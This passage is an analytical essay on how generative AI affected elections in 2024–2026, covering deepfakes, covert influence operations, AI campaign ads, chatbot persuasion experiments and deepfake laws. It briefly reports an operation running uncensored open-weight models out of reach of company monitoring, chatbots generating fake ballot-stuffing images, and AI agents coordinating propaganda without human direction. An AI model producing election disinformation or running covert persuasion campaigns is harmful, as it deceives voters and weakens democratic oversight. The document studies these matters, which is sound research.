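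The US government reached similar conclusions. The intelligence agencies' update of 23 September confirmed that Russia was using AI alongside traditional techniques. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, the intelligence office that assesses foreign influence operations, said that AI had not "revolutionized" them. James Rubin, a State Department official, told Bloomberg that "old-fashioned media" was the main factor in Russia's efforts abroad (*Russia Smeared Kamala Harris With Deepfake Video, Microsoft Says*, 2024). These officials were judging foreign operations, but much of the AI content that went viral came from domestic sources.

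In Taiwan's January 2024 election, a Chinese operation used deepfake videos to promote a false "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. According to Carr and Köhler, Microsoft called the operation the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election, but others quickly exposed the videos.

The Turing researchers reported in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) that most of the misleading AI content that went viral in Britain came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. They also described a Russian-linked operation called CopyCop that used chatbots to rewrite news stories. Like DC Weekly, CopyCop left instructions to the model in some of its articles. Many of its articles attracted little attention, though Russian influencers spread some of the material to tens of thousands of people.

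A few American fakes spread much further because well-known people shared them. The Turing researchers found that the spread of a fake video of Harris, made as a parody, peaked after Elon Musk reposted it without saying it was a parody. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, with no sign of bots among them. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during an attempt to assassinate Trump. The ten most influential accounts that shared it included three news organisations and a fact-checker, which showed it to more people by reporting that it was fake.

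Some AI content reached large audiences, but there is no good estimate of how many voters saw any of it. Its reach depended more on the following of the person who posted it than on the software used to make it, much as Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in 2023.

### Whether it changed votes

In January 2025, Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that the institute's researchers had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. The IET had described the institute's earlier findings more strongly, writing that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the British, French and European results. Showing that the fakes had no meaningful effect is much harder than finding no conclusive evidence of one, which is all Stockwell reported.

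In an election decided by one percentage point, switching slightly more than half a percent of voters from the winner to the loser would reverse the result. A fake seen by a tenth of voters could do that by changing the votes of about one in twenty of those who saw it. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would not reliably detect the change. Researchers would need to compare people who saw the fake with similar people who did not, and counts of incidents don't provide that comparison. IPIE, despite its warnings, agrees that the effect on particular elections remains difficult to measure.

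There are still reasons to think any effect was small. Stockwell noted that there were few AI fakes and that the people who saw them often already agreed with the message. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. In another experiment, eight months of online advertising aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. If professional campaigns with large budgets persuade so few people, a few fakes probably persuade few too. These experiments tested ordinary campaigning, though, not the effect of a false scandal released two days before a vote.

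Surveys that ask voters whether deepfakes influenced them are poor evidence, because people are bad at judging what influenced them. In one survey that Gilbert + Tobin mention, 48% of American respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice. Such a high figure is hard to reconcile with how few fakes anyone found.

Slovakia's election worried people most before 2024. Two days before the vote on 30 September 2023, a recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Šimečka's party came second. The recording may have reduced its vote, but the party could also have lost without it.

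In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI copy of Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. According to Tuquero, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-made voices in such calls. It also fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million. A jury acquitted him of 13 felony charges in June 2025. Biden won the primary, and nobody knows how many people the call kept at home. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

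Romania is the only one of these countries where a court threw out the vote. In December 2024, its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the little-known nationalist Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly won. Declassified intelligence files had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him. In its ruling, the court mentioned the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI, along with undeclared campaign money. But the files dealt mainly with networks of accounts and paid influencers, and the court did not identify any AI-made fake that had swayed voters. AI's role in Georgescu's success is still unclear.

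The lack of evidence is less reassuring for local elections. Stockwell notes that fewer fact-checkers and officials watch them and that voters may have less fixed opinions of the candidates. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, found that people treated most deepfakes in the national campaign more like memes than evidence, but it also thought that less visible contests might be less resilient.

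### What happened to trust

Several politicians tried to claim the liar's dividend by dismissing unwelcome evidence as AI-made. In August 2024, Trump said that the crowd in a photo of Harris's rally near Detroit was AI-made, although other evidence confirmed that it was real. He had earlier said the same of a montage of his gaffes, which a group that opposed him had made from real clips. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that this was "nearly impossible". Robinson lost the election, but his loss alone doesn't show how many people believed him.

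Ordinary users made similar accusations, though they had nothing to hide. Some claimed that Biden's televised address about leaving the presidential race was fake, citing the colour of his skin. In Britain, people decided that a candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse. Stockwell partly blamed exaggerated talk about AI, which he thought helped conspiracy theories spread. He also found voters confused about whether election material was genuine, and female politicians distressed by deepfake pornography of themselves. Such pornography falls outside the five claims, but it could discourage women from standing for office.

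For *Generative AI Generating Concerns* (2025), Farooq, van den Hoogen and colleagues surveyed 2,929 people in the Netherlands, Germany and Poland in three rounds around the 2024 European Parliament elections to measure the effect of AI-made content on trust. People who reported seeing more AI-made disinformation came to view the election as somewhat less fair and were somewhat less satisfied with democracy in the EU. Reported exposure to AI-made content in general had the opposite effect on both views. The study relied on what people thought they had seen, and some may have mistaken genuine material for AI, or been quicker to suspect disinformation because they already distrusted the election.

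## Competing explanations, tested against 2025 and 2026

People used generative AI widely in 2024, but researchers found few deceptive fakes and no election result that AI had clearly changed. The four main explanations for this imply different things about later elections.

One explanation is that the defences worked. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a voluntary accord against deceptive AI content in elections. They promised to work on tracing and labelling such content and to look for it on their platforms, but did not promise to remove every deepfake. Image generators blocked requests for pictures of candidates, American states passed laws on political deepfakes, and regulators fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls. If these measures limited the harm from AI in 2024, later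 elections should see more harm wherever the measures weaken.

Another possible explanation is that the tools were not ready. Video generators were clumsy in 2024, and campaigns were still learning to use them. If so, better tools should bring much more AI content and perhaps the effects people had feared. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned that the success of 2024 should not "be mistaken for stability".

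Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* that persuasion, distribution and demand limit the effect of any AI misinformation campaign. For AI-made misinformation to matter, people must produce more of it, voters must see it, and it must change their minds. Simon and Altay regard getting voters to see it as the main obstacle, because voters already get more campaign messages than they can absorb; spending on the 2024 American elections exceeded $15 billion. On this view, AI content could multiply in later elections without changing many votes.

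The last explanation is that the counts are too low, mainly because AI-written text is hard to spot. If so, 2024 only looked quiet, and closer searches should keep finding previously unnoticed operations.

### Whether the defences held

The requests that Meta's image generator refused are easy to count, but the effect of refusing them is hard to judge because nobody knows how many people gave up, edited a photograph or tried another tool. A determined propagandist could make most fakes cheaply without AI, so the refusals probably stopped more jokers than propagandists.

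By 2026, the safeguards had obvious gaps. Between February and August, Brennan Center researchers tested popular chatbots on common falsehoods about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected the conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. In follow-up tests in October, major models made fake election images more readily than before. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an account in The Atlantic of tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

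If refusals had prevented a flood of AI content in 2024, weaker refusals should have led to one in 2026. AI content did surge in the American midterms that November, but the part researchers measured was paid campaign advertising, which these refusals were not mainly meant to stop. No comparable count of anonymous fakes exists. The companies had also kept some defences in place. On election day, *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) reported that leading AI developers had set up teams to watch for abuse.

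Disclosure laws did little to make AI advertising visible. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no AI disclosure. Most of these campaigns may not have broken any law. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the lack of disclosure on many ads.

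### What better tools changed

The midterms are the best test so far of whether better tools would bring more AI content. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, searched for AI ads by following news reports and looking for disclaimers, AI visuals and deepfakes. Its first count, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), put spending on these ads at $19.7 million or more by late May, equal to about 1% of what congressional and governors' campaigns had spent on advertising by then. By September, the group had found at least 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

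Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reported that the totals reached 220 ads and more than $137 million in October, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a figure more than 3,000 times that of 2024. The increase is real, but the ratio is very sensitive to errors in the small 2024 total. If researchers had missed $1 million of AI advertising in 2024, the true ratio would be below 200.

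In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, which fits the idea that campaigns had been waiting for better tools. But campaigns had also become bolder. In June 2026, PolitiFact cited a November 2025 study in which campaigns said they were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and public to react badly. They also saw signs that this was changing. Some strategists still worried in April 2026 that deepfakes would make voters think their makers were dishonest. Fear of embarrassment can keep a campaign from using AI even when the tools are good enough, so it should be added to the four usual explanations.

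The October figures also show that a small number of videos got a great deal of paid exposure. Campaigns had spent an average of more than $600,000 to run each of the 220 ads. AI had made the videos cheaper to produce, but campaigns still had to pay for people to see them. The figures include every ad that campaigns generated or enhanced with AI, whether or not it was false. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cited them in a story that said AI disinformation was "flooding voters' feeds", which they don't establish.

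Some of the ads mixed real and fake material. PolitiFact examined clips that showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading his X posts aloud. He had written the posts, but the footage was fake. Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported heavy Republican losses, although Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the AI ads. These results make it hard to believe that AI advertising is unusually powerful, but they don't rule out a small effect. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and the president's party usually does badly in midterms anyway.

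Republican strategists told Javaid that they had much left to try. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) reported that data AI companies had collected during the campaign would help aim future ads at very specific audiences. Simon and Altay give a reason to doubt that this will help much. In experiments with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, messages tailored to the reader were persuasive, but not measurably more so than untailored ones.

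Individual fakes continued to appear outside the United States. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won by a wide margin.

Foreign propagandists did not always make good use of better tools. Graphika, which investigates online influence campaigns, found that most AI content from Russian and Chinese state campaigns was crude, according to the newsletter writer endhitz in *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*. Deepfakes of Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey discussing India's rise attracted almost no attention. The same newsletter mentions a University of Southern California study in which AI agents coordinated a propaganda campaign without human direction. If weak tools had been the main obstacle, propagandists with access to much better ones should have achieved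 more by now.

### What AI did for covert operations

The best-documented case of a propaganda outlet using a language model is DC Weekly, a fake American news site whose output more than doubled after it adopted GPT-3. Wack and colleagues collected almost everything it published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. A list of incidents might count the whole site as a single incident.

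Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. Wack and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a comparison with the earlier, busier months. They also confirmed the jump with a regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a sudden break in a trend at a known date.

This supports the prediction that AI would raise output, but it is an imperfect test of Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues' cost argument, which compares an AI draft with a post that someone has to write. Before using AI, DC Weekly's operators mostly copied articles rather than writing them, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little more than the outlet's name. Copying costs almost nothing, so the extra output doesn't show that AI saved money on writers' wages. Wack and colleagues also could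 not observe the operation's costs.

AI made rewriting cheap. The operators could now give Fox News stories a more cynical slant or translate Russian state media into English. A statistical measure of how many topics a typical article covered rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They also used the model to score possible source articles for importance, which is part of an editor's job. The cost test leaves out savings of that kind.

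Wack and colleagues randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both cases. As in the GPT-3 experiment, though, participants saw the articles because the researchers showed them, not because they came across them on their own.

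Better text can sometimes also help a propagandist find an audience. In October 2026, according to Ahmed, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to write the stories and to invent the seven reporters whose names they carried. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, said the stories seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets were publishing them. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that generative AI does not make distribution easier, but here convincing text gave the propagandists access to the outlets' readers. How many people read or believed the stories is unknown.

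OpenAI could catch this operation because the operatives used its product. Insikt Group, a research team at the security company Recorded Future, reported in 2025 that the Russian-linked operation CopyCop was running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, where OpenAI could not monitor it. Casanova, Gadek and colleagues have since studied 2,646 French articles from the campaign. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues had expected propagandists to move to open-weight models, and at least one major operation did. AI companies' misuse reports will not cover operations like CopyCop unless the operatives also use a monitored product.

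Investigators also rely heavily on operators' mistakes, such as the instructions that DC Weekly and CopyCop left in their articles. A more careful operator would leave no such evidence, so the counts of AI text are almost certainly too low, though nobody can say by how much.

One way to avoid this problem is to start with what people shared rather than what journalists noticed. Simon and Altay describe a study that did this with 2 million WhatsApp messages in India. Of the 1,858 that went viral, fewer than two dozen (about 1%) contained AI-made content. The researchers could have mistaken AI-written text for human writing, but they were unlikely to have missed a flood of AI pictures and videos.

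Even large amounts of undetected text would not show that AI changed votes. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which interfered in the 2016 American election, employed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its height. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that they reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users without generative AI. Researchers still debate whether the campaign made any difference. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters in 2024, the effect would have appeared in the polls or in turnout, but they accept that subtler effects could have gone unnoticed.

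### Whether chatbots can change votes

The evidence that most challenges Simon and Altay's scepticism comes from two large studies, published in December 2025, that tested how well chatbots persuade people in conversation. Sam Altman had raised this danger in 2023.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. They ran the experiment around the 2024 American presidential election, with more than 2,000 participants, and around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025) reported in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes. In Canada and Poland,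 opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied persuasion on political issues rather than candidates. They ran three experiments in Britain with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

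Larger models were more persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 percentage points. Extra training for persuasion mattered more, raising a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and a better prompt raised it by up to 27%. Personalisation did little, as Simon and Altay would have expected. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

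Hackenburg said in a University of Oxford press release that, with extra training, very small and widely available models could match the persuasiveness of huge proprietary ones. A company's refusals would not stop a propagandist who used a small open-weight model. This finding weakens the case for relying on company safeguards in future elections, whatever those safeguards achieved in 2024.

These effects might not appear in a real campaign, for several reasons. A shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale does not mean that 3.9% of votes change, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 in their support for Harris will probably still vote for Trump. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, and it is unclear how people would respond outside an experiment. Simon and Altay raise the more basic problem that researchers pay participants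 to have the conversation, whereas a campaign has to find people who want one.

If a campaign invites a million voters to chat with a chatbot and one in 200 accepts, it gets 5,000 conversations. Even if the chatbot changed one in 25 of those people's votes, a generous assumption, the campaign would gain only 200 votes. If all million had the conversation, as participants in a paid study do, the campaign would gain 40,000 votes at the same rate. Simon and Altay cite research that similarly concluded that AI can match human persuasion when people have to listen, but that traditional campaigning is still easier to expand.

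If voters were already asking a chatbot about politics, its developer could influence many of them without paying to recruit them. Simon and Altay cite an international survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. They expected its use to grow, but thought that public scrutiny and the law would restrain a company that tried to manipulate its users. The two experiments measured only what a chatbot can do once someone is talking to it, so they don't show whether those restraints would hold.

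### Whether the warnings helped

People also disagree about whether the warnings did any good. If the warnings led people to prevent a disaster, its absence is not evidence that they were wrong. The warnings helped produce the technology companies' accord, and the Brennan Center noted that several states had created advisory bodies on AI. Simon and Altay themselves acknowledge that alarm about AI may have contributed to the mild outcome, and that overreacting may do less harm in the long run than underreacting. But nobody has measured how many fakes the accord or the advisory bodies prevented, and some of the clearest responses, such as the American ban on AI voices in automated calls, followed real incidents.

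Critics think the alarm itself did harm. *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2025) argues that panic over AI was a bigger problem for democracy than the AI images were. Simon and Altay cite a survey from the 2024 presidential election in which four in five respondents worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and people who followed more news about AI worried more. This doesn't show that the news caused the worry, since anxious people may seek out such stories.

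A US experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch provides better evidence of cause and effect. Some people who read sweeping warnings about disinformation became less satisfied with democracy and more supportive of strict limits on online speech. The warnings were about disinformation in general, so the result may not fully apply to warnings about AI. Another study found that alarming coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in printed news, which some people would consider an improvement. Simon and Altay expect any harm from the warnings to be small compared with the long decline of trust in institutions.

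Warnings about trust continued with Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, which reported experts' fears that voters would start to doubt genuine material. Such warnings may help people resist fakes, but may also give them another reason to doubt what is real.

The argument over speech is about how lawmakers responded to the warnings. In *The AI Election Panic*, Calvet-Bademunt (2025) urged them to avoid outright bans on political deepfakes, because AI content had had limited impact and such bans could restrict legitimate expression. Inserra, of the libertarian Cato Institute, made a similar case to American lawmakers on First Amendment grounds.

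In September 2024, California passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes after Elon Musk shared the parody video of Kamala Harris. The video's creator sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in 2025 for violating the right to free speech. Lawmakers were responding to a real video as well as to predictions, but the law they wrote was broad enough to threaten political satire. Requiring labels on AI-made advertising would restrict less speech, though judging by the midterms, a patchwork of such rules leaves most AI videos unlabelled.
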